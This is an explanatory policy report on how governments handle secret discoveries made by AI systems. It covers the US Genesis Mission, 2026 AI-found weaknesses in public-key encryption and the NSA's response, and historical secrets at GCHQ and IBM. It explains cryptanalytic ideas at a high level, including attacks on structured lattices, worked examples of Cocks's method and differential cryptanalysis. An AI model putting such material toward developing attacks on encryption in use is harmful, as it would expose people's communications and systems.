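# Governing secret scientific breakthroughs produced by state-controlled AI systems

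## What is a secret breakthrough from a state-controlled AI system?

A secret breakthrough is a new scientific or technical result that its holder deliberately withholds from others. Governments have kept such results secret for generations, mostly in weapons design and codebreaking. They do this through classification, which formally marks information as secret and carries penalties for anyone who discloses it. AI systems now produce many new mathematical results, attacks on codes and engineering designs. Governments own some of those systems, pay for work on others, and can ask the companies that run the rest to keep their results secret. Someone has to decide which discoveries to hide and for how long, when a rival's AI may be about to make the same discoveries.

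The best public view of that supply came on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published a batch of mathematics from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI gave the model. OpenAI classes 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% come with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and OpenAI has withdrawn three. Most took a single prompt to a single AI agent and a few hours of computing, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). One 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. No one had previously proved that a strip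 of that kind was free of zeros. OpenAI chose to publish these results while holding the only model known to have produced them. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said it was still working out how to release the model responsibly.

### Three degrees of state control

Here, a state-controlled AI system means one that a government owns, directs through contracts, or can stop from publishing. These forms of control give a government very different amounts of power, and much of the argument about secrecy depends on which of them it has.

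Ownership gives a state the most control over an AI system. The US Department of Energy, for example, is building the American Science and Security Platform, which combines government supercomputers, datasets and AI agents. Federal officials and laboratory staff decide what it works on and who may use it. If it produces a sensitive finding, the government already has it.

Under a contract, a company builds the AI and the government sets the task. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, began running OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer it had moved to a classified network earlier that year. The work includes studying how plutonium ages. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025), the Department of Energy agency that oversees the weapons laboratories, calls the arrangement a partnership and gave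 no terms in its announcement. The example doesn't fit perfectly because the government owns the computer, but OpenAI made the model, and the laboratory decides what to ask it and keeps the results.

In the weakest kind of control, the system stays in private hands and a government asks or orders its owner to keep a particular result secret. In 2026, for example, AI companies found weaknesses in encryption that people use every day and agreed with the US government on what to reveal.

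One company can fall under more than one of these headings. OpenAI's models run on Venado, and the Department of Energy lists the company as a partner in its AI programme, yet OpenAI published the October mathematics itself. It makes more sense to ask who controls a given system or result than whether a whole company is "state-controlled".

### The Genesis Mission

The main public example of a state platform is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project and instructs the Department of Energy to build the platform described above, including robotic laboratories in which AI directs the experiments. At the launch, the department said it aimed to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade" (McKenzie,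 2025).

*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), from the White House, puts total commitments by more than 15 federal agencies at over $5 billion. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the parts include over $250 million for research awards from the Energy Department's budget and over $800 million from outside partners, some of it in kind, such as Google's $40 million in AI usage and cloud credits. The Defense Department said it was on track to commit more than $1.5 billion in all.

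IFP, a Washington policy institute, found that most of the early Genesis funding came from the Energy Department's regular annual appropriations rather than from new money. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $1.2 billion for a new office that would pay for Genesis and several new supercomputers. This would raise the department's total AI spending from $889 million to $1.97 billion, though Congress may approve different amounts.

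The department picked its first 278 projects in July 2026. *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (Department of Energy, 2026) lists 168 led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19 by companies and 4 by nonprofit organisations. By October the first-year total had reached 297. The twelve largest new awards, worth $159 million together, went to subjects such as fusion, enzyme design, particle physics and quantum computing, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026). Most of these projects look like ordinary open science, and the project list alone gives little reason to worry about secrecy.

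But seven of the department's original 26 Genesis challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. One is to have AI search the archive of old weapons research, including classified test results. Another is to speed the handover from warhead designers to manufacturers. A week after the executive order, NNSA (2025) asked industry for ideas on developing AI inside classified systems and said it wanted "self-improving AI models" for physics and engineering.

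In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) and a production plant in Kansas City designed with AI and built with 3D printing. Crews dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over Utah. NNSA calls it the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis platform and says the process was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing.

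The three laboratories lead only 23 of the first 278 Genesis projects. Los Alamos and Sandia together lead 13, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026), and Livermore leads the other 10. Tri-Valley CAREs, a campaign group that monitors Livermore, thinks the count is misleading. About 89% of the laboratory's requested budget for 2027 is for nuclear weapons work, and the group argues that even basic-science projects there strengthen the staff, machines and models that weapons designers rely on. That seems right, but it doesn't show that any particular Genesis project has a weapons purpose. The group's main demand is that the department disclose which projects do.

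Very little is public about how Genesis handles classified results. Trump's order mentions classification only as existing rules that apply to dataset access, platform security and outside collaborators. It doesn't specify how to decide whether a new result from an AI agent should become secret, or who decides. It requires the Secretary of Energy to write policies on who owns inventions from AI-directed experiments, and to report to the President each year on scientific advances and publications, but it doesn't require a public version of that report. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, saw the order as a chance to modernise oversight of dual-use research, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends.

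The laboratories presumably apply their existing classification rules. There is little evidence on whether those rules can keep up with AI systems that produce results by the hundred. One small clue is that the department's 2027 budget request includes $1.4 million for computer tools that identify classified information, compared with $2.2 million in 2025. Los Alamos, Livermore and the department's headquarters did not respond when Scientific American sought comment for its article on Genesis and nuclear weapons.

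### China

China also clearly intends to use AI for science, but the public record is thin. Its science ministry and main research-funding agency launched an "AI for Science" programme in March 2023, and in August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, put science first among the fields in its "AI Plus" plan. But the plan has no budget or list of projects to compare with the Genesis figures. Little is public about what AI work China's weapons institutes do, or how Chinese officials decide whether a result can be published.

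A Chinese analyst can read the Genesis project list and budget request, while an American analyst has much less public information about China's work. The public evidence justifies little confidence in claims that China has a large hidden stock of AI discoveries, or that it has none.

### Some discoveries keep better than others

A proof, an algorithm or a flaw in a cipher fits in a file. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement of the zeta-function result takes nine lines. Whoever copies such a result has all of it, can often check it on an ordinary computer, and needs no help from the person who found it. A rival can also reach it independently, using only thought and computing power. But a short result leaves few outward signs, because it needs no factory or test range that a satellite could photograph.

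Know-how is harder to steal. Someone who obtained the drawings of Aires Tide would know the shape of one vehicle. The savings in time and cost presumably come from what the designers and machine operators have learned about which designs print well, and a newcomer would have to learn much of that through practice.

Other results are of little use without rare facilities or materials. Los Alamos, for example, has giant X-ray machines that film mock weapon materials as they implode. If a finding about plutonium leaked from such a place, a foreign scientist would need plutonium, and probably a comparable machine, to test it or build on it.

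AI may blur these distinctions. One of the Genesis challenges is to build autonomous laboratories whose experiments scientists can run and repeat from anywhere in the country. If a robot's instructions capture a skill that used to depend on a technician, a thief can steal the skill by copying the instructions. This is a guess about where the technology leads, but it would make more of science as hard to keep secret as a proof.

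### How a secret ends

A secret can end in five ways. The first is independent rediscovery, in which another group reaches the same result without access to the original work. The rediscovery rate is the chance per year that some outside group does this while the result is still secret.

Espionage is theft by a rival. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI who used to work at Livermore, told Scientific American that the Energy Department should spend some of its Genesis resources on cybersecurity to guard against espionage. In a leak, an insider passes the result to the press, the public or another government, either deliberately or through carelessness.

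Fourth, outsiders can infer something about the result from the holder's behaviour. A government that suddenly replaces a cipher it had called safe gives them a reason to look for the flaw. Even from a public announcement, such as NNSA's own figures for Aires Tide, a foreign weapons designer can learn that the method works and roughly what it saves, which helps in deciding whether to spend money on the same idea. Finally, the holder can release the result deliberately, as OpenAI did with its mathematics.

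A discovery's secrecy lifetime is the time until a rival or the public also has it, whether through rediscovery, theft or a leak. Any one of these ends the secrecy, so small risks add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders have a 10% chance each year of rediscovering a result and an independent 5% chance of obtaining it through theft or a leak. The probability that it stays secret is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%, for one year and 46% for five years. If rediscovery were the only risk, the five-year probability would be 59%.

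Real risks don't stay constant like this, especially with AI. Much depends on the capability gap, the time by which a rival's best AI system trails the discoverer's. The rival may have almost no chance of finding a hard result until its system catches up, after which a single prompt might be enough if someone thinks to ask the question.

The same arithmetic applies to hoarding, which means keeping a stock of secret breakthroughs for advantage when disclosure would let others use them or defend against them. With the invented numbers above, a government that started with 100 secrets would expect to be the only holder of about 46 after five years. It often wouldn't know which 46, because a rival that has found or stolen a result also has good reason to keep quiet about it.

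## What happened when AI models found weaknesses in encryption in 2026?

In 2026, AI models at two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and have kept the details secret in consultation with it. This is the weakest of the three degrees of state control, because the systems are private and their owners agreed with a state on what to disclose.

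The public learned of this in the same week that Anthropic published separate research on a newer kind of encryption, and many people confused the two. Outside cryptographers have examined the published research and don't think it currently threatens anyone's data. The panic in early December was about the other findings, which only a small group has seen.

Both sets of findings concern public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, and lets a phone check that a software update comes from its maker. Its security depends on mathematical problems that nobody is supposed to be able to solve quickly. The two main methods in use today are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a problem about points on a curve. A large enough quantum computer could solve both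 problems. Nobody has built one, but governments and companies want to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics, before anyone does. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that sets civilian encryption standards, has been releasing post-quantum standards since 2024.

### The published lattice results

Two of NIST's standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper. Finding the grid point closest to a given spot is easy on paper but, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard in the hundreds of dimensions these standards use. Both standards use "structured" lattices, which have extra symmetry that makes keys shorter and computation faster but may also give an attacker something to exploit.

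Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical way to exploit a weakness in lattice cryptography. Anthropic showed the results to several outside cryptographers on November 16 and published them on November 30. The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel that includes those cryptographers, posted its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

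The main result is an algorithm that a quantum computer could use to solve problems on structured lattices, which have k blocks of size n. For a fixed number of blocks, its running time is n^O(log n), where the O stands for an unspecified constant that multiplies log n. This running time, called quasi-polynomial, grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential. Cryptographers had believed that the difficulty of these problems grew much faster.

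Anthropic's algorithm is not a practical way to attack ML-KEM or ML-DSA today, although the formula can make it look like one. Both standards use blocks of size 256. With a constant of 1, the formula would give 256^8, or 2^64 steps, which large ordinary computers can already manage. But the formula leaves out the constant, and the exponent also rises with the number of blocks. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to attack the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need vastly less computation than that and are still far beyond practical reach.

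The new algorithm gains its advantage as n grows, but the standards' designers keep n at 256 and add blocks to increase security.

CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and nobody knows whether the improvements will reach practical systems. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*, an article for the news site The Record, that Anthropic said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". But Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its results strengthen the case for lattices without the extra structure.

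The panel recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, using the highest security level each application can support, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a failed method quickly. It also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. This information would be useful to everyone else, but companies have little reason to publish it unprompted.

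Anthropic also told the US government about the lattice results before publishing. Outside experts had two weeks to examine them, and readers could compare Anthropic's account with CIRG's on the first day. Openness was easy to justify in this case because nobody could have used the algorithm to read anyone's messages.

### The unpublished weaknesses

Most of what the public knows for certain about the other findings comes from a short statement that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued on December 5. Researchers at each company found the weaknesses separately, "in recent months", while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly to the government and had since consulted it closely on what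 to disclose and when.

A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method is harder to deal with than a software bug. Programmers can usually fix a bug without replacing the method. If the method is weak, owners have to replace it in every website, phone and machine that uses it, and the encryption in some equipment can't be changed.

The companies named no algorithm and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither the companies nor the government has explained whether the weaknesses break the affected standards completely or only undermine some of the assumptions behind them. The companies also didn't say whether they had found the same weakness. If they had, within months of each other, a third group might soon find it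 too.

### What the government told the public

The National Security Agency (NSA), the main US codebreaking and eavesdropping agency, had spoken first, on December 2. It advised operators of national security systems, the government's most sensitive classified and military networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In the notice, which Tsai (2026) quoted at length in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use".

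On the same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office said in a joint public statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", although the NSA was also telling some people to hurry.

Replacing encryption takes years, so the owner of a system may have to start now to be ready for an attack that is still some way off. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, which puts a message sent today at risk even if nobody can read it until 2030. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said people were reading too much into the advisories and called the matter a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency.

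Still, the agencies ruled out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. Their wording is consistent with an expensive attack that a rich state could already use against a few chosen targets, though no public evidence suggests that one exists. Anthropic and OpenAI's later assurance that there is no immediate threat "to the public" doesn't rule one out either.

In guidance that accompanied its notice, the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some widely used for websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin note that the agency didn't describe any of these methods as broken or weakened, and that none is currently approved for use in national security systems. The NSA suggested larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a possible stopgap. Some of the urgency predated the AI findings. Otto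 (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that a January 1 deadline under the agency's existing encryption rules was a month away.

Outsiders soon began searching the guidance for clues. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the methods on the list that the secret finding may be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves, and one that works on ordinary computers. The security expert Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was broken. He added that cryptographers define "broken" differently from most people. (They often use it for any attack that is cheaper than the designers promised, even a wholly impractical one.)

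Neither the companies nor the agencies have confirmed these guesses, which may be wrong. But foreign codebreakers can draw the same inferences from the list.

NIST (2026) issued its own statement late on December 3. It told organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography and promised an earlier timetable for retiring older methods. It also said it remained confident in its new standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert who became one of the main critics of the secrecy, thinks this research was the lattice papers (*Silence at NIST, Panic on X*; Soghoian, 2026). On his reading, NIST didn't address the private disclosures at all.

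British officials also confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed, and said it posed "no immediate threat".

### How fast the companies are moving

Anthropic and OpenAI said they had brought forward their own move to post-quantum encryption from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. These plans may be better evidence of how serious the weaknesses are than anyone's descriptions of them.

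Other organisations had later deadlines. In March 2026, Google brought its recommended deadline forward to 2029. In June, President Trump signed an order giving federal agencies until 2030 to protect the keys on their most important systems, until 2031 for digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish everything. Two companies that know what the weaknesses are plan to finish about three years before the first federal deadline.

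The AI companies' early move suggests they take the problem seriously, but it doesn't show how bad the problem is. They would have good reason to move early in any case, because they probably have newer systems than most government agencies and are obvious targets for foreign spies.

### The reported pause and the proposed rules

Much less is certain about what happened in private, because the press accounts rely on unnamed sources. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios on December 6, traced AI companies' contacts with the government back to the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google reportedly told the government that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

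According to VandeHei, this alarmed the NSA, and the Trump administration asked the companies to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared China might steal it. VandeHei couldn't establish whether every company complied. He also reported that the NSA issued its December warning sooner than even the companies expected, and that they welcomed it.

VandeHei claimed that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays their release. He wrote that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but he didn't name them or explain the objections. He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime, and largely approved of how the government handled the encryption problem.

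Reuters published a more detailed account of the pause the same day, in a story that Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two anonymous people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one of the two said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

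The same people said the NSA was considering new rules and had shared its proposals with the companies. One proposal would require people in the AI industry to hold a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work. Another would limit how far commercial users can use AI to look for weaknesses in encryption. A third would let the NSA see any significant codebreaking result first. Reuters could not determine whether the NSA intended these as formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them.

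The claim that the government asked for a pause now has fairly good support. According to Constantin (2026), *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, The Information reported a pause at OpenAI on November 30, and on December 3 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to stop. The outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, so the four reports are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be. The claim about hidden reviews of unreleased models has much weaker support and should carry less weight until someone confirms it on the record.

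If Anthropic paused its cryptography work in October, it is also unclear why the company still showed its lattice results to outsiders in mid-November and published them two weeks later. It may have finished the research before the pause, or the pause may have covered only attacks on encryption already in use.

On December 8 the NSA replied that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It said it was working with the companies because foreign intelligence services were targeting their models, research and staff (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). This falls short of a denial, because an agency could ask for a pause in one narrow field and still believe that it wasn't slowing technology in general. The NSA didn't say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA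 is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

Two of the three proposals would partly formalise what the companies already do. The companies reported their findings to the government before any rule required it, and they say they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Requiring security clearances would be a bigger change. Private companies would keep the models, but the government would decide who could do the research and have a say in what they published. Reuters noted that clearance requirements have rarely restricted theoretical science, and nobody has publicly explained what law would support this one.

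### How much should they disclose?

The case for keeping the attack methods secret is strong. An attacker could use a published method at once, while defenders would need months or years to replace what it breaks. Publication would also expose messages that adversaries have already collected, which no later upgrade can protect. Many of those messages will matter less as they age, so even a delay of a year or two has some value. The risk of theft is another reason for secrecy, because a mathematical attack is easy to copy and spies have fewer places to steal it from when fewer people hold it.

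The critics mostly want to know which methods are affected and how badly. At the moment a bank with thousands of systems can't tell which to replace first. Valsorda thinks RSA might serve as a stopgap, so a bank that believed him would start with its elliptic-curve systems. But Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and says it received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. A bank that followed his advice would have to treat almost everything as urgent.

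Independent experts can't help much, because they can't examine the findings. Soghoian understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. This leaves the NSA as the most useful public source of technical information, but many cryptographers don't trust an agency that breaks codes. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. If it did, that would raise the question of how they were handled under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the government's procedure for deciding whether to reveal such flaws. Only people with access to classified information can answer these questions.

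Johnson describes online speculation that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the December 2 announcements. Soghoian is more worried about a rushed upgrade. He compares it to the worldwide effort before 2000 to fix software that couldn't handle the new date, except that programmers then had years to plan and test. A rushed upgrade can take important systems offline, and it costs more than a planned one.

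He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly, with NIST rather than the NSA as its main voice. One objection is that each extra briefing creates another chance of a leak. Another is that naming the affected method would help a rival narrow its search, but this seems weak here because only a few public-key methods are in wide use. A rival with a capable AI system can try them all, starting from the NSA's list.

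On the public evidence, the government and the companies have good reason to keep the methods secret, but they seem to have a much weaker case for refusing to name the affected standards. People who have seen the findings may have a reason that outsiders can't know, for instance that naming a standard would suggest the method. A panel like CIRG could check such a reason without publishing anything.

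### Should the research stop?

Pausing the research goes further than keeping its results secret. The best argument for a pause is that a spy can't steal an attack that nobody has developed, and the companies could use the time to improve their security. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a podcast that codebreaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide how the work proceeds and who sees the results.

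But his company also signed the December 5 statement, in which Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reported that large companies and independent experts think research controls would harm national security. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign AI companies would do the work that Americans could not.

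The timing lends that objection some support. One person who spoke to Reuters said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If those figures apply to cryptography, and Chinese researchers have kept working, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead. Both conditions are uncertain, because a general estimate of the capability gap may be wrong for a specialised field, and little is public about Chinese laboratories' work on cryptography.

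Clearances would also be a problem, because American AI companies employ experts from many countries. The other person who spoke to Reuters said some foreign cryptographers could lose the right to read their own work if it were classified.

Deciding which research the rules should cover would also be hard. In a footnote to its assessment, CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption in theoretical computer science about the minimum time any computer needs to solve certain logic problems. A rule limited to codebreaking could easily miss a result like this refutation, while a rule broad enough to include it would also cover much ordinary mathematics.

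## How long have classified discoveries stayed secret?

How much a government gains by hiding an attack on encryption depends partly on how long the secret lasts. For a few classified discoveries, historians now know when the holder had the result and when someone else did. The discoveries in cryptography stayed secret for between a few months and sixteen years. Soviet spies obtained the design of the first plutonium bomb before the Americans had tested it.

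Governments usually admitted to a secret discovery long after others had made it public, which can make the secret seem to have lasted longer than it did. Britain lost its lead on one invention in 1976, when American academics published it, but did not admit to its own earlier work until 1997.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

That invention was public-key cryptography, the family of methods at the centre of the 2026 encryption scare. James Ellis, a cryptographer at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, started from a practical problem. In the 1960s the armed forces had to deliver secret keys to everyone who sent or received coded messages, and the number of keys had become hard to manage. Like everyone else, Ellis assumed the keys were unavoidable, because a recipient without secret knowledge would be no better able to read a message than an eavesdropper.

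Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that a 1944 Bell Telephone report changed his mind. Its unknown author suggested that the person receiving a phone call could add noise to the line and then subtract it. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, and the caller would need no secret. Ellis realised that this worked because the recipient took part in the encryption.

Ellis then proved that the same thing was possible with written messages. In his proof, the recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in a huge table and openly sends the result, x. The sender uses a second table to combine x with the message. The recipient uses a third table, together with k, to get the message back. All three tables can be public. If they are large and random enough, nobody can work backwards from x to k. He wrote this up in January 1970, but the tables would have been too big to make,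 so GCHQ needed a formula that did the same job.

Clifford Cocks found a method for "non-secret encryption" in 1973, within six weeks of joining GCHQ. He had just left a doctorate in number theory, and he told the mathematics magazine Chalkdust that he did most of the work at home in one evening (*In conversation with Clifford Cocks*). *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, November 20, 1973) describes the method.

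The recipient picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out only their product, N. The sender raises the message, a number C, to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder, D. To recover C, the recipient finds two more numbers:

- P′, chosen so that P × P′ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by Q − 1
- Q′, chosen so that Q × Q′ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by P − 1

D to the power P′ then leaves the same remainder as C when divided by Q, and D to the power Q′ leaves the same remainder as C when divided by P. Together, those two remainders identify C.

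For example, let P be 5 and Q be 7, so that N is 35, and let the message be 2. Dividing 2^35 by 35 leaves a remainder of 18, which the sender transmits. The recipient works out that P′ is 5 and Q′ is 3. Dividing 18^5 by 7 leaves 2, as does dividing 18^3 by 5. The only message below 35 that fits both remainders is 2.

An eavesdropper can factor 35 instantly, but Cocks estimated that factoring a large N would take about N^(1/4) steps. For a 100-digit N, that is roughly 10^25 steps.

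In April 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described the encryption method now called RSA. In their method, the recipient chooses the power to which the sender raises the message, whereas in Cocks's method the power is always N. Ellis considered the two methods variants of the same thing.

Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson found a different approach. His first version, in January 1974, required three transmissions. In his simpler later version, two people start from the same public number x, and each picks a secret number, a or b. One sends x^a and the other sends x^b, each keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large public number. Each then raises the number they receive to their own secret power, so both end up with x^ab, which they can use as a key. An eavesdropper would have to work out a or b, and nobody has published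 a quick way to do that on an ordinary computer.

Williamson wrote up the simple version of his key-exchange method on August 10, 1976, although Ellis says he had thought of it much earlier. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford had presented the general idea of public-key cryptography at a conference that June, and they published the same key-exchange method in November.

GCHQ misjudged how close the Americans were to a working method. *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article by Bomgardner from the NSA's history centre, describes a classified paper that Ellis wrote in July 1976. Ellis agreed that the Americans' concept could work but thought they had little idea how to achieve it. They had an answer about a month later. On October 15, NSA official Andrew Arenth wrote a memo conceding that the secret was out. Few people knew more about the subject than Ellis, but he couldn't tell from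 the Americans' published work how soon they would catch up.

Ellis's idea stayed secret for about six and a half years, and Cocks's method for just under three and a half. Williamson's key exchange stayed secret for between three months and just under three years, depending on when he thought of it.

GCHQ released its account on December 16, 1997, three weeks after Ellis died. Cocks says the immediate reason was that he was due to give a talk and expected awkward questions about his early work. A GCHQ spokesman also credited the new government's drive for openness, according to a New York Times article reprinted in UC Irvine's *History of Public-Key Cryptography* (2000).

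Historians had some reason to be cautious about the dates, because GCHQ had put retyped papers online and wouldn't supply the originals, according to Campbell's *Going to War over Prime Numbers*. But Arenth's 1976 memo refers to Williamson's secret work of 1974, which is good evidence that GCHQ didn't invent the story later. GCHQ's director also published facsimiles of Ellis's two 1970 papers (Hannigan, 2016, *Front doors and strong locks*).

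### What GCHQ failed to see

Ellis set out to solve the problem of distributing keys, so Bruce Schneier can't be right that the British didn't see the mathematics as a solution to it. Schneier made this claim in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998), where he argued that GCHQ discovered the mathematics but never understood why it mattered.

Schneier argues more convincingly that public-key cryptography was more useful to businesses than to the military. Military units get their keys through the chain of command and rarely need to exchange secrets with strangers, whereas a shop and its customers do so all the time. Cocks says that very few people outside government took a professional interest in cryptography in 1973, and that he didn't foresee how the technology would develop.

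According to Schneier, GCHQ also missed digital signatures, which let anyone check who sent a message. Cocks's method could have produced them without any new mathematics. In the example above, the owner of the two primes could sign the number 18 by applying the private step to it, which gives 2. Anyone could then check the signature by raising 2 to the power 35 and dividing by 35, which leaves a remainder of 18, but only someone who knew the primes could easily have found the 2.

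Digital signatures also turned out to have military uses. Campbell reports that a leading American designer of arms-control equipment first read about the idea in Scientific American. By 1986, monitoring boxes around a Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan were using RSA.

GCHQ had a good reason not to build the system. Cocks says it seriously considered the idea and correctly decided that the special hardware would cost too much for an invention meant to save money. Williamson couldn't prove that non-secret encryption was secure, and wrote in one of his papers, "I have come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption." He wanted help from someone who knew more number theory, but he couldn't ask an outsider.

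Cost explains why GCHQ didn't use the invention in the 1970s, but not why nobody there thought of digital signatures. Diffie recalled that Ellis told him, within an hour of their meeting, "You did much more with this than we did." GCHQ shared Cocks's method with allied agencies, but there is little sign that Britain gained much from its years as sole inventor.

### Differential cryptanalysis

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret much longer. It is a way to find a cipher's key by encrypting pairs of messages that differ in a way the attacker has chosen. A team at IBM knew about it by 1974, while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted for civilian use in 1977.

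DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds, mixing in part of the secret key in each round. An attacker trying to follow a single message soon loses track of it. But when two messages are encrypted with the same key, the key cancels out of the difference between them, so the attacker can follow that difference.

Each round also passes the data through lookup tables. In the first table, 8 of the 32 input pairs with one particular difference produce the same output difference. An attacker who can string together enough likely steps of this kind can work out parts of the key from the final difference.

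IBM chose the substitution tables in the Data Encryption Standard (DES) to make differential cryptanalysis as hard as possible. Don Coppersmith, a member of the design team, describes one of its rules in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). For any given difference between two inputs to a table, no more than 8 of the 32 possible pairs could produce the same output difference. He says that IBM kept its reasons secret after talking to the NSA, because they would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

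DES was public, so for more than a decade cryptographers could study tables that IBM had designed to resist an attack they had never heard of. According to Coppersmith, IBM was concealing the tables' resistance to that attack, though many suspected it was hiding a weakness.

The open rediscovery of differential cryptanalysis took about two years. In 1988, Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against a Japanese cipher, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began their work in Israel. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining how it worked. Biham and Shamir described the method in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, dated July 19, 1990. It was faster than trying every key for versions of DES with up to 15 rounds, one fewer than the real standard uses.

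Differential cryptanalysis had stayed secret for about sixteen years, or longer if the NSA knew of it before IBM did. Coppersmith told Biham and Shamir that IBM had known of the technique before them shortly before their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, went to the publishers. He published the standard's design rules in May 1994.

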